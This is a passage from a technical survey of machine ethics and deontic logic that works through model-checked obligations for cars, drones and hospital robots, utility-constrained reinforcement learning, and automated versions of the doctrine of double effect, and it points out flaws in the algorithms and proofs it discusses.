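The 2021 version gives the worst-case complexity as O(2σ(|T| + c + |T|·2^|A|)), where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, c is the complexity of finding the extreme values, and |A| is the length of the temporal formula. Doubling the size of the automaton at most roughly doubles the time the temporal check takes, as can adding a single symbol to the formula. Automaton size is usually a bigger problem than formula length, because designers can keep formulas short, but a model of several cars is the product of their automata.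 Ten cars with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

For a conditional obligation, the first τ steps of every history must determine whether the condition is true, where τ is fixed. The program explores all beginnings of that length and compares actions using only those where the condition is true. With σ transitions per state, the number of beginnings grows as σ^τ, so three transitions per state and ten steps give 59,049. The printed algorithm mistakenly sets an action's worst value to the largest, instead of the smallest, of the worst values found for its beginnings. It would give an action with possible values from 1 to 2 after one beginning and from 5 to 6 after another a worst value of 5 instead of 1.

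### Where comparing intervals goes wrong

The third step does not match Horty's definition. In the delivery robot's table, the intervals are [2, 9] for the corridor, [6, 6] for the lift and [1, 7] for waiting. No interval lies entirely below another, so the program keeps all three actions. Waiting leaves the robot in its dock, so the program would report that the robot has no obligation to leave. Under Horty's definition, the robot does have that obligation, because the corridor dominates waiting.

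The appendix to the 2020 paper contains a proof that the test finds exactly the optimal actions. In that proof, one action is by definition at least as good as another if and only if its worst value is at least the other's best. Horty uses that comparison only for plain sets of histories, and the proof leaves out the background states. The proof is therefore correct at most for a car that shares the road with no other agents. Even then, the test misses ties. An action worth between 1 and 6 is worse than one that is always worth 6, but the test keeps it because it discards an action only if there is a gap between the two intervals.

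The program may keep too many actions but never too few, because the test discards an action only when every one of its histories is worse than every history of some other action. When the program reports an obligation of the plain form, the car has that obligation, but when it reports none, the car may still have one. Permissions have the opposite problem. The program could report that the robot is permitted to wait at its dock when it is not, which is the more worrying mistake in a safety check.

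To fix this, the program can compute an interval for each combination of the car's first action and the other agents' first actions. Waiting would then have the intervals [1, 1] and [7, 7], and the corridor would have [2, 2] and [9, 9], so the program would discard waiting. The amount of computation grows with the number of combinations of first actions that the other agents can choose.

### The highway controller

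The 2021 case study concerns a controller, published by Alain Girault in 2004, that lets a car merge onto a highway and leave it. If every car has the controller, no two cars collide, and each one either completes its manoeuvre or abandons it safely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned the controller into an automaton small enough to print as one diagram. Their Python program uses an existing model checker, nuXmv, for the temporal checks. They report the verdicts but no running times, so the study gives no evidence of how the method would perform on larger models.

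The first checks covered what the car can achieve. It can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and there is a future in which it never collides. The next checks showed that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions forever, or even at the next step, except in the state where it has given up entering the highway. In the model, another car that lacks the controller can crash into it at almost any time, so nothing the first car does can rule out a collision. This is McNamara's objection about the other driver who might run a red light.

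Adding a condition does not help. Even given that the car never collides, it has no obligation to see to it that it never collides, just as the delivery robot has no obligation to see to it that the nurse blocks the corridor, given that she does. (A condition about the whole future does not meet the algorithm's own requirement of a fixed number of steps, but the answer follows directly from the definition.)

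Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model. They removed most routes to a collision, assuming that a second car avoids them, and gave the first car an option not to yield, which leads to a collision only if the second car drives aggressively. They tried two sets of weights, and the table gives the verdicts for the state passEntry, where the first car may have to yield.

| Statement | Original model | Second car, yielding weighted heavily | Second car, other weights |
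|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step | false | true | false |
| The car may refrain from deliberately waiting (rule 6) | true | false | true |
| The car may make sure that it does not wait | false | false | true |

In the original model, rule 6 is true because, from passEntry, the car always waits until it has the right-of-way. Its waiting is inevitable and therefore not deliberate, so a car that can only wait oddly counts as permitted to drive assertively.

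In the changed model, no choice of weights gives the car both an obligation to avoid a collision and permission to drive assertively. The only alternative to waiting is not to yield, which leaves a collision possible. The car is permitted to drive assertively only if not yielding is an optimal action, and in that case it has no obligation to avoid the collision. Human drivers combine the two because they can usually rely on others not to be reckless.

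The weights that produce the obligation are also odd. Yielding dominates not yielding only if it is at least as good even when the second car gives way and the road is clear. Suppose the values reflected what drivers care about, say 6 for yielding, 9 for passing safely without yielding and 0 for a collision. Neither action would dominate the other, and the car would have no obligation to avoid the collision. The designers obtained the right duty by giving safe passage without yielding a lower value than it plausibly has. Using probabilities would be more natural, since a small chance of a very bad outcome could then outweigh a small gain in time.

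They also considered an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. In the original model, it has permission to reach the exit within four steps. In the changed model, they weighted considerate driving so that the best histories spend at least one more moment on the highway, and the ambulance no longer necessarily has permission to leave early. They call this an ethically difficult position. The model checker was useful here because it revealed a consequence of the weights. The designers can now change them, ideally so that the values depend on whether there is an emergency.

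### From the model to the road

These verdicts concern which obligations the car has. Whether it meets them is a separate question. In the changed model with yielding weighted heavily, the car at passEntry ought to avoid a collision, but the automaton still contains the action of not yielding, and a controller that selects it violates the obligation. A controller that always takes an optimal action meets every obligation, so engineers have to check that the car's controller does this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) address both questions for learning agents, and modify an agent's policy where it conflicts with the agent's obligations.

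A real car can also behave differently from its model. Girault's guarantee covers only roads where every car has his controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows how to narrow this gap for RSS. It models the cars' motion as well as their choices, and uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide along the lane. It then turns the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof. In simulation, monitors derived from the model measure how well it matches the motion of the simulated cars, and any counterexample prompts a return to the model. The highway automaton contains no speeds or distances, so such a monitor would have very little to compare with a moving car.

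## Obligations of learning agents that act under uncertainty

The highway car had no duty to avoid a collision unless its designers chose odd weights, because dominance does not account for how likely the other driver is to behave recklessly. Expected utility does, since it is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding the results. An agent has an expected ought to see to it that A if every action with the highest expected utility guarantees A.

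In the delivery robot's table, let p be the probability that the nurse blocks the corridor:

```
Corridor:   2p + 9(1 − p)  =  9 − 7p
Lift:       6
Wait:       1p + 7(1 − p)  =  7 − 6p
```

The robot ought to take the corridor if p is below 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the lift if p is above it. At exactly 3/7 the two routes tie, and the robot only has to leave its dock, since waiting is never best.

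Dominance did not settle the choice between the routes, whatever the robot knew about the nurse. If every background state has some chance of occurring and the robot's choice does not affect these chances, a dominated action cannot have the highest expected utility, so every dominance ought is also an expected ought. Expected utility can also require the robot to hedge. When waiting was worth 5 with the corridor blocked and 8 with it free, the robot had no dominance ought, but under expected utility it ought to wait if p is between 1/4 and 2/3.

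Comparing expected values also resolves McNamara's driver example. Suppose keeping the promise is worth 10 points more than staying at home, and dying on the way is worth a million points less. The driver then ought to go as long as the chance of a fatal crash is below about one in 100,000. In the wet floor example, the floor lowers the average value of taking the corridor and of waiting by the same amount, so the designer no longer has to decide whether the floor is an agent.

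The designer now has to supply the probabilities that Horty wanted to avoid. The sizes of the utilities also matter. If a quick delivery is worth 900 instead of 9, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the robot ought to take the corridor unless the chance of a bed in the way exceeds 99.5 percent.

### Obligations based on what the agent believes

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs. Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly after a meal. The patient has just eaten, but the chart contains a mistake, and the doctor thinks an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one. Giving the anaesthetic has a value of 1 if the patient's stomach is empty and −1 if it is not, and withholding it has a value of 0 either way.

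The doctor has three different oughts in this situation:

- Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has in fact eaten.
- Subjectively, she has no obligation either way. This ought compares actions by dominance across everything she cannot rule out, and neither action dominates.
- Doxastically, meaning according to her beliefs, she ought to give it. Its expected utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0 for withholding it.

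Ramírez Abarca and Broersen suggest that the third ought helps to excuse her for the death, but whether it does depends heavily on the value assigned to a death. If that value is −1, she ought to give the anaesthetic even if she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will kill the patient. If it is −1000, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic unless she thinks that chance is below about 0.1 percent, so a doctor who gives it when she thinks the chance is 10 percent has no excuse.

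The excuse is more convincing if the chart left her with no doubt. The logic can express what she would believe after learning something, and if she learned that the patient had not eaten, she would be certain of it. But the logic has no operator for what she ought to do after learning something. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call finding an adequate set of axioms for such conditional oughts a complicated open problem.

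The belief-based ought can also conflict with dominance. The doctor knows which action she is taking, and the definition makes her probabilities conditional on what she knows, so her own choice can count as evidence about the patient. The same can happen with the delivery robot. If it believes that the nurse blocks the corridor on 90 percent of the days when it sets off that way and on 10 percent of the days when it waits, the corridor is worth 2.7 on average, the lift 6 and waiting 6.4. Under the definition, the robot ought to wait, even though the corridor is better than waiting whatever the nurse does, and waiting may not make her less likely to block it. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own choice should count as evidence. A designer who thinks it shouldn't can require the robot's beliefs about the nurse to be the same for all its actions.

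The logic has a sound and complete set of axioms and is decidable. One axiom strengthens "ought implies can" by requiring that if an agent ought to bring something about in this sense, it must be possible for the agent to do so knowingly. A robot that could deliver the medicine only by a lucky guess therefore has no duty of this kind to deliver it.

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, by contrast, a norm such as "give the anaesthetic if you believe the stomach is empty" either applies or doesn't, and any doubt the doctor still has makes no difference.

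### The expected ought in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), introduced expected act utilitarian logic (EAU) to describe the obligations of such agents. They unroll the MDP into a tree of moments. Each possible run is a history, and its history value is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ. Other agents are represented only through the transition probabilities, so the nurse's behavior is reduced to the probability p and she has no duties of her own.

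The quality Q of an action a in state s is:

```
Q(s, a)  =  Σ over next states s' of
            Pr(s' | s, a) × ( R(s') + γ × max over a' of Q(s', a') )
```

Under the expected ought, an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its highest-quality actions guarantee. The equation for an action's quality is, except for notation, Richard Bellman's equation for optimal decisions, which many reinforcement learning methods try to solve. An action is therefore optimal in the logic exactly when it is optimal in the Markov decision process (MDP), and value iteration can find it.

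An example from the 2022 paper, without discounting, shows how the "max" works. One action leads to 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its quality is 7.5. The other leads to a second choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble that pays 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The gamble is worth 6.8, so the quality of the second action is 7. The agent ought to take the first. (The paper prints "ought implies can" without the operator for possibility, so that an agent that ought to do something does it. Its own example refutes this if the agent takes the second action.)

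Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent will choose well later. For the man invited to the wedding, accepting has a quality of 10, because he could behave, and declining has a quality of 5. The possibilist answer is therefore that he ought to accept, even if he would certainly misbehave. The designer can instead treat his misbehaviour as a chance event with probability r. Accepting is then worth 10(1 − r), so he ought to decline if r is above 1/2. An engineer who models a robot's later lapses as either choices or chance events is taking a side in this dispute, probably without noticing.

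The formulas inside the ought operator come from PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. For instance, P≥0.95(eventually delivered) means that the medicine arrives with probability at least 0.95. This makes agency less demanding, since an agent no longer has to guarantee the outcome itself. The assassin on a windy day can now see to it that the victim is hit with probability at least 0.9. Likewise, a robot that any visitor could stop can have a duty to make delivery very likely. The thresholds need not be arbitrary, since engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components.

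### Finding the duties an agent already has

The 2022 checker works like the one for the highway car, except that it finds the optimal actions by value iteration instead of by comparing intervals, and uses PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the checker to search for obligations that designers had not thought of. There can be more than 100,000 short formulas, and most of the true ones are trivial, so their tool learns from a person's ratings which formulas are interesting. In a pilot study, four computer science graduate students rated the obligations of an agent on a small grid with a cliff. Formulas from the trained tool scored 66 out of 100 on average and random ones scored 13, a large difference but one based on very few raters.

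Under one of the interesting formulas, the agent ought to enter a certain cell next to the start with probability at least 0.6. Any move on this grid succeeds 70 percent of the time, so the formula mainly reflects the agent's best first move. Like the dominance ought, the expected ought covers only what the first action guarantees.

### The strategic ought and the drone

In 2024 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore moved from single actions to whole policies, which specify an action for every state. Once the policy is fixed, chance is the only remaining source of uncertainty, and a program can compute the probability of any event. The agent has a strategic ought to see to it that A if A is true under every optimal policy.

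Their example is a drone that has to reach a hospital and avoid a playground. Suppose arrival is worth 100 points, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the wind sometimes pushes the drone over the playground without delaying it.

| Route | Steps | Expected utility | Chance of flying over the playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 81 | 20% |
| Middle | 3 | 72.9 | 4% |
| Long | 4 | 65.6 | 0% |

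The only optimal policy takes the short route and is certain to reach the hospital. The drone therefore strategically ought to reach the hospital, even though its first action alone could not guarantee this. But suppose the designer wants the chance of crossing the playground to be at most 5 percent. The drone has no obligation to meet this limit, because its optimal policy violates it. That policy makes the chance at least 20 percent, so the drone is even obligated to bring about this side effect, as happened with the side effect in the earlier case.

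A checker for strategic obligations can distinguish a faulty reward from incomplete training. If the optimal policy violates the limit, the reward is wrong, and more training will make the drone violate the limit more reliably. If the optimal policy respects the limit but the trained policy does not, the reward may be fine and the training incomplete.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use a policy-gradient method to repair policies that conflict with an obligation. Such methods gradually adjust the probabilities with which a policy chooses each action. In the illustration, the repair would start with a drone that always takes the short route and shift some flights to safer routes. If those flights all move to the long route, the drone can still take the short route on one flight in four, and its expected utility falls by 11.5 points to 69.5. If they move to the middle route, the drone can take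 the short route on only one flight in 16, but its expected utility falls by just 7.6 points. A repair based only on the constraint can therefore lose more expected utility than necessary.

Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on whether the 5 percent limit applies to the average risk over all flights or to the risk on each flight. The average is within the limit, but on days when the drone takes the short route, the children below face a 20 percent risk.

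### Improving a policy within a constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the deterministic policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy a PCTL constraint. The basic constraint has the form "with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does". For example, the drone might need to have at least a 0.95 probability of reaching the hospital without first crossing the playground.

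The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one by one. At each state it does the following:

1. It computes the probability of success from every state under the current policy.
2. For each available action, it averages the probabilities of success of the states to which the action may lead.
3. It discards the actions whose average is below λ.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest utility if this improves on the current one.

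Suppose the drone starts with the long route. The short route has a success probability of 0.8, so the algorithm discards it. The middle route has a success probability of 0.96 and a higher utility than the long one, so the drone switches to it and keeps it. Unlike the normative supervisor for Pac-Man, this method takes the constraint into account when it chooses the policy.

Makarova and Abbas state as a theorem that the algorithm ends in a constrained local maximum, meaning a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permissible change in a single state would improve. The proof has a gap because steps 2 and 3 test a new action using probabilities from the old policy, and switching to that action can change those probabilities.

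A counterexample is a robot at a dock that can either deliver medicine to the ward or drive to a charging station whose only exit leads back to the dock. The reward is 10 at the station, 1 per step in the ward and 0 at the dock, the discount factor is 0.9, and the constraint requires delivery with probability at least 0.9. The robot's initial policy is to deliver at once, which is worth 9. Under that policy, a robot at the station would return to the dock and then deliver, so the station has a success probability of 1 and driving there passes the test. Driving there also improves utility, so the algorithm switches to it. The robot then shuttles between dock and station forever and never delivers the medicine. The algorithm will not switch back, because delivering would lower utility.

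The test can also be too strict. Suppose a robot reaches the ward directly in 95 percent of cases and otherwise ends up at a side door, where it could give up and do more valuable work. If it gave up there, its overall chance of delivery would still be above the required 90 percent. But the algorithm also requires a 90 percent chance of delivery from the side door, so it rejects a change that improves utility and respects the constraint.

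Both problems can be fixed by recomputing the probability from the initial state under the changed policy before accepting a switch. Every accepted switch would then satisfy the constraint and improve utility. Since there are finitely many policies, the algorithm would still stop, now at a true local maximum. It would have to solve an extra system of equations for each candidate action.

The experiments used two very small models. Makarova and Abbas found the true optimum by trying every policy and compared it with their algorithm's result.

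| Model and constraint | Best utility possible | Result of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 states: reach state 3 with probability ≥ 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| 4 states: reach state 2 before state 3 with probability ≥ 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| 6 states: reach state 2 with probability ≥ 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| 6 states: reach the goal without meeting the hazard, with probability ≥ 0.85 | 168.42 | a local maximum |

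In the third row, the algorithm got stuck at a third of the possible utility. Letting it sometimes switch to a random permitted action helps it escape. For the last constraint, the algorithm with its best setting found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs. The runs took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, but speed on six states is weak evidence of speed on larger models. A six-state model with at most five actions per state has at most 15,625 policies, so trying them all is easy, whereas a model with 100 states and four actions per state has about 10⁶⁰.

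The table also indicates how much a constraint can reduce achievable utility. On the six-state model, the third constraint lowers the maximum from at least 168.42 to at most 78.71, a loss of more than half. On the four-state model, the second constraint lowers it by at least 1.07 points, which is very little.

### Where a constraining duty comes from

Expected act utilitarian logic derives duties from utility, and these algorithms maximise utility subject to duties. If both use the same utility, the constraint has no effect, because an agent that follows an optimal policy already meets every duty that holds under all optimal policies. If the drone's duties came from its mission reward, it would have a duty to take the short route, and repairing its policy would make it violate that duty.

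A duty to spare the playground must therefore come from a second scale of value. Makarova and Abbas accept this and distinguish two rewards. The explicit reward describes the mission, for example that a home care robot should finish its tasks quickly. The implicit, deontic reward is supposed to give rise to the duties, such as that breakfast comes after the shower on most days. The agent first finds all the policies that are best on the deontic scale, then picks the one among them that does most for the mission. The designer writes only the formula and leaves the deontic reward implicit.

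This two-level problem is not in general the same as maximising the mission reward under the formula, although Makarova and Abbas say it is. Suppose the deontic reward is −1 for each flight over the playground and 0 for any other. The policy that maximises this reward takes the long route, which has no risk, so the mission reward does not affect the choice. The 5 percent limit also allows the middle route. For the two problems to agree, the deontic reward would have to be as high for every flight by the middle route as for one by the long route, even if the flight crosses the playground. One can choose such numbers, but only after working out which routes satisfy the formula.

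Makarova and Abbas see a similar circularity. Rewards for single steps cannot capture some requirements in a related temporal logic, and they suspect that the same is true of PCTL. The designer would then have to assign values to whole histories, and would need a criterion for which histories are good. That criterion would come from the formula, which was itself supposed to follow from the utilities. Makarova and Abbas concede that this seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary. Other stit logics already manage without one. Van Berkel and Lyon mark some worlds as ideal, and *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* labels some of each agent's actions as allowed. A drone with a mission reward and a PCTL formula is in much the same position, because people stipulated its duty and its utility ranks the ways of complying.

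Engineers have other ways of combining a mission with a limit. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the drone crosses the playground. Another is a constrained MDP, which maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity within a bound. The four approaches lead to different flights:

| Approach | What the designer specifies | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
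| Penalty | 20 points per crossing | short route |
| Penalty | 100 points per crossing | middle route |
| Penalty | 500 points per crossing | long route |
| Constrained MDP | at most 0.05 crossings per flight on average | short route once in 16 flights, otherwise middle |
| PCTL constraint, no randomness | crossing probability at most 0.05 | middle route |
| Two scales | crossings are bad, then the mission counts | long route |

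Any penalty between about 51 and 182 points makes the drone take the middle route, but this range depends on the mission reward. If someone raises the value of arrival from 100 to 1000 for urgent deliveries and leaves the penalty at 100, the drone goes back to the short route. A limit on probability does not depend on the reward, and people who live near the playground can understand it without knowing the other numbers.

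The constrained MDP comes closest to the PCTL constraint. For a single event such as crossing the playground, the two express the same limit, but the constrained MDP can achieve slightly higher expected utility (here 73.4, compared with 72.9) because it allows random choices. PCTL is better suited to nested requirements, such as that whenever a patient calls, help arrives within five steps with probability at least 0.9. This has to hold at every call, whereas a limit on the average over the whole run would let good service in the morning make up for neglect at night.

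A formula is either true or false, so it does not distinguish a policy that misses the limit slightly from one that ignores it. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes to turn each norm into a real-valued degree of compliance, which a controller can use to adjust continuously. The probability inside a PCTL formula can serve a similar purpose, because a crossing probability of 6 percent is closer to the limit than one of 20 percent.

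The difference matters most when no policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose a storm closes the middle and long routes, leaving only the short route and a faster path straight across the playground. No policy now reaches the hospital with a 95 percent chance of avoiding the playground, so the constrained algorithm has no policy to start from. A deontic scale that counts playground crossings still ranks the two remaining routes and selects the short route.

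## Combining a utility test with prohibitions

People had to set the drone's limit on flying over the playground, because the risky route earned a higher mission reward. The other systems that combine utility with prohibitions are easier to judge by comparison with a program that uses utility alone. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one such program, Jeremy, based on Jeremy Bentham's version of act utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by net pleasure and counts everyone equally.

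In full, the calculation multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure and adds up the results. Jeremy asks its user for less. For each person and action, the user picks one of five amounts, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Suppose a hospital robot can bring Ben a painkiller now, which may wake Ann in the next bed, or wait until morning:

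| Action | Ben | Ann | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Wait | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

Jeremy recommends delivering now, which seems right. But suppose the robot has no painkiller and takes Ann's from her bedside table. If the user rates Ann's loss the same as her lost sleep, the total is still 1.1. The program cannot represent that the painkiller was hers, or that Ben gets relief through her loss.

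The scale is also very coarse. The worst rating is −2 and the lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a remote chance that Ann dies lowers the total by only 0.4 points, and a mild pleasure that Ben is very likely to get (0.8) outweighs it. A finer scale would fix this problem but not the first one. Anderson and colleagues accept that the theory can permit killing one person to save five, which is the organ-transplant objection.

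They therefore turned to W. D. Ross's theory, which lists seven duties, each of which can be overridden by a stronger one. The duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, but Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between duties. Their next program, MedEthEx, learns such a procedure for cases where a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, and states which is right. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept. From four of the 18 possible cases, the program learned a principle that covered the rest. However, it can learn only where ethicists agree, and 18 cases are few enough for an ethicist to answer them all directly.

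### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, rooted in Catholic theology, directly restricts the pursuit of good outcomes. An action with good and bad effects is permissible only if the agent does not intend the bad effects or use them as a means to the good ones, and the good effects outweigh the bad. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) encoded the doctrine for a theorem prover. One of their reasons is that people's answers to moral dilemmas tend to fit it, whatever their background. This tendency is a good reason to expect people to understand a machine that follows the doctrine, but it doesn't show that the doctrine is correct.

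Their language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, can express what an agent believes and intends as well as what it ought to do:

```
K(a, t, φ)       at time t, agent a knows that φ
B(a, t, φ)       a believes that φ
I(a, t, φ)       a intends that φ
O(a, t, φ, χ)    given φ, a ought to see that χ
```

The rest comes from the event calculus, an older formalism for reasoning about change. It represents the world with fluents (facts that can start or stop being true, such as "P1 is dead") and the actions that change them.

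Ordinary first-order logic can produce contradictions when it is used to reason about knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. If Moe owns the knife, first-order logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe", which implies that the agent does know the killer is Moe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or intention with a simple symbol before it calls a first-order prover. It then applies the rules for knowledge, belief and intention separately.

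The formal version of the doctrine has five clauses. In them, Γ is the background knowledge, σ the situation, α the action, μ the utility of a fluent at a moment, and H the last moment considered. Γ ⊢ A means that A is provable from Γ, and Γ ⊬ A means that it is not. The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to".

```
F1    Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, a does not do α)
F2    Γ ⊢ [ sum over moments t+1 to H of
            (μ of fluents α starts − μ of fluents α ends) ]  >  γ
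F3a   Γ ⊢ I(a, t, some good effect)
F3b   Γ ⊬ I(a, t, e)  for every bad effect e
F4    Γ ⊢ ¬(e ▷ g)    for every bad effect e and good effect g
```

Ending something bad counts as a good effect, and ending something good counts as a bad one. The formal version omits a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because that condition requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

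F1 lets an action pass unless the program can prove it is forbidden, unlike the rule for the intensive-care robots. F1 and F3b also require the program to establish that no proof exists, which no program can do in every case for a language this expressive.

F2 is the utilitarian part. The informal doctrine requires the good to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, and γ sets that amount. Because γ applies to the difference between good and harm rather than their ratio, killing 99 people to save 100 has the same margin as killing one to save two. The margin also depends on the horizon. If an action saves one more life than it takes, the sum grows by one life's value at every later moment, so it exceeds any fixed γ when the horizon is long enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. That is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more effects, but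 a longer horizon can make F2 easier to satisfy.

### Switching a trolley and pushing a man

Both test cases begin with a runaway trolley heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop the trolley and kill P3. Each death has a utility of −1 per moment, and γ is 0.5.

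F1 holds in both cases because no axiom forbids either action. For F2, the program simulates what happens with and without the action. Two people end up dead without it and one with it, a gain of 1 per moment. Read literally, the formula for F2 would not count this gain, because the action prevents two deaths and does not end any, so the calculation presumably compares the two simulations. F3a and F3b hold because the agent intends to save P1 and P2 and no axiom implies that it intends P3's death.

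Only F4 separates the cases. To test whether an effect is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in that effect and checks whether the good effect still occurs. In the switching case, the trolley still misses P1 and P2 without P3, so P3's death is a side effect and the doctrine permits switching. In the pushing case, nothing would stop the trolley without P3, so his death counts as a means, F4 fails, and the doctrine forbids pushing.

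Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report these times:

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background knowledge | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Deciding F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The prover needed another 0.57 seconds in total for F1, F3a and F3b across both cases. That is fast enough for many decisions on a ward, but too slow when a trolley is a second away. A ward would also need far more than 39 formulas.

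The deletion test is too crude for medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous and later relieves her pain. Deleting every formula that mentions the patient also removes her relief, so the nausea seems to count as a means to the relief, and F4 forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a similar difficulty in which a bat hits a window and both effects involve the window.

The test can also give a plausible answer for a strange reason. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine guns that lock unless the shot is ethically permissible. In one simulation, the prover takes less than a second to show that an attacker's gun must lock. In another, the police can save four officers by killing the attacker, and the prover takes three seconds to show that their gun must not lock. By the 2017 test, the attacker's death is not the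 means of saving the officers, because if one deletes the attacker, nobody is in danger. This is strange because one would naturally say that the death is the means of saving them.

### HERA and the house that would not evacuate

Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel avoid deleting people by describing causes explicitly. Their software library HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) takes a causal model of a situation, and a model checker tests whether an action satisfies the formulas of an ethical principle. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), the principles include utilitarian calculation, double effect and the Pareto principle from economics. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. People can therefore apply several principles to the same model and see where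 the verdicts differ.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example that they built in Juno, their group's reimplementation of HERA. A fire breaks out at night in a smart home that can turn on the lights, call for an evacuation, do both or do neither. The model contains these mechanisms:

```
lights_on         :=  turn_on_lights
people_can_see    :=  lights_on ∨ daylight
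people_leave      :=  call_evacuation ∧ people_can_see
people_are_safe   :=  people_leave ∨ ¬danger
```

Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a utility of 10. Turning on the lights and calling an evacuation therefore has a total utility of 9. Turning on the lights alone has a utility of −1, while doing nothing or calling an evacuation in the dark has a utility of 0. The utilitarian principle therefore selects doing both.

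Under double effect, a bad consequence must not cause a good one. In HERA, x counts as a cause of y if both are true and y would become false if x were set to false and the mechanisms determined everything else. If the lights were off, people couldn't see, wouldn't leave and wouldn't be safe. The lights are therefore a bad consequence that causes a good one, safety, so double effect forbids turning them on to evacuate the house. It also forbids the other three options, including doing nothing, because HERA's version requires the total utility to be positive.

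Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this problem, and they think many people would have approved the model after reading it. A daytime test would have missed the problem because nobody needs the lights by day. As printed, the model also breaks two more conditions. It lists the lights being on, which has negative utility, as an intended consequence, and it lists no intended consequence with positive utility.

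The developers of Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be neutral, and the electricity use would be a side effect, since people would be just as safe if the lights used no electricity.

This repair is dangerous because the same move makes it permissible to push P3:

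```
trolley_stops     :=  P3_on_track
P1_P2_safe        :=  trolley_stops
P3_dies           :=  P3_on_track
```

With `P3_dies` set to false, the trolley still stops and P1 and P2 are still safe. P3's death then counts as a side effect of his being on the track, just as the electricity is a side effect of the lights. A designer can restore the ban by assigning a separate negative utility to P3's being hit, but the doctrine's conditions do not require this. The deletion test would have ruled out the push, because it removes P3 altogether. HERA's test correctly treats the nausea as a side effect, since the drug would relieve the pain even without it.

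The verdict therefore depends on how finely the designer divides up the events. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that people have to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change.

### Ranking plans by what they violate

Prohibitions can also be ranked, as in an agent that Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster presented in 2016. Its ethical policy orders principles by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. An uncrewed aircraft with a failing engine, for example, might treat landing among people as worse than breaking a rule of the air. The agent ranks the available plans by the principles they violate and chooses the least unethical one, so it can still act when every plan violates some principle.

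A model checker can verify that the program chooses this way. Dennis and Fisher describe a related study in which a robot can step in when a person walks toward danger. The robot compares its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot itself third. The checker ran the agent's code with two or three tasks and every combination of rankings. Under each law, either task in a pair could be better, or the two could tie, which gives 27 combinations for three tasks under a single law. The check confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

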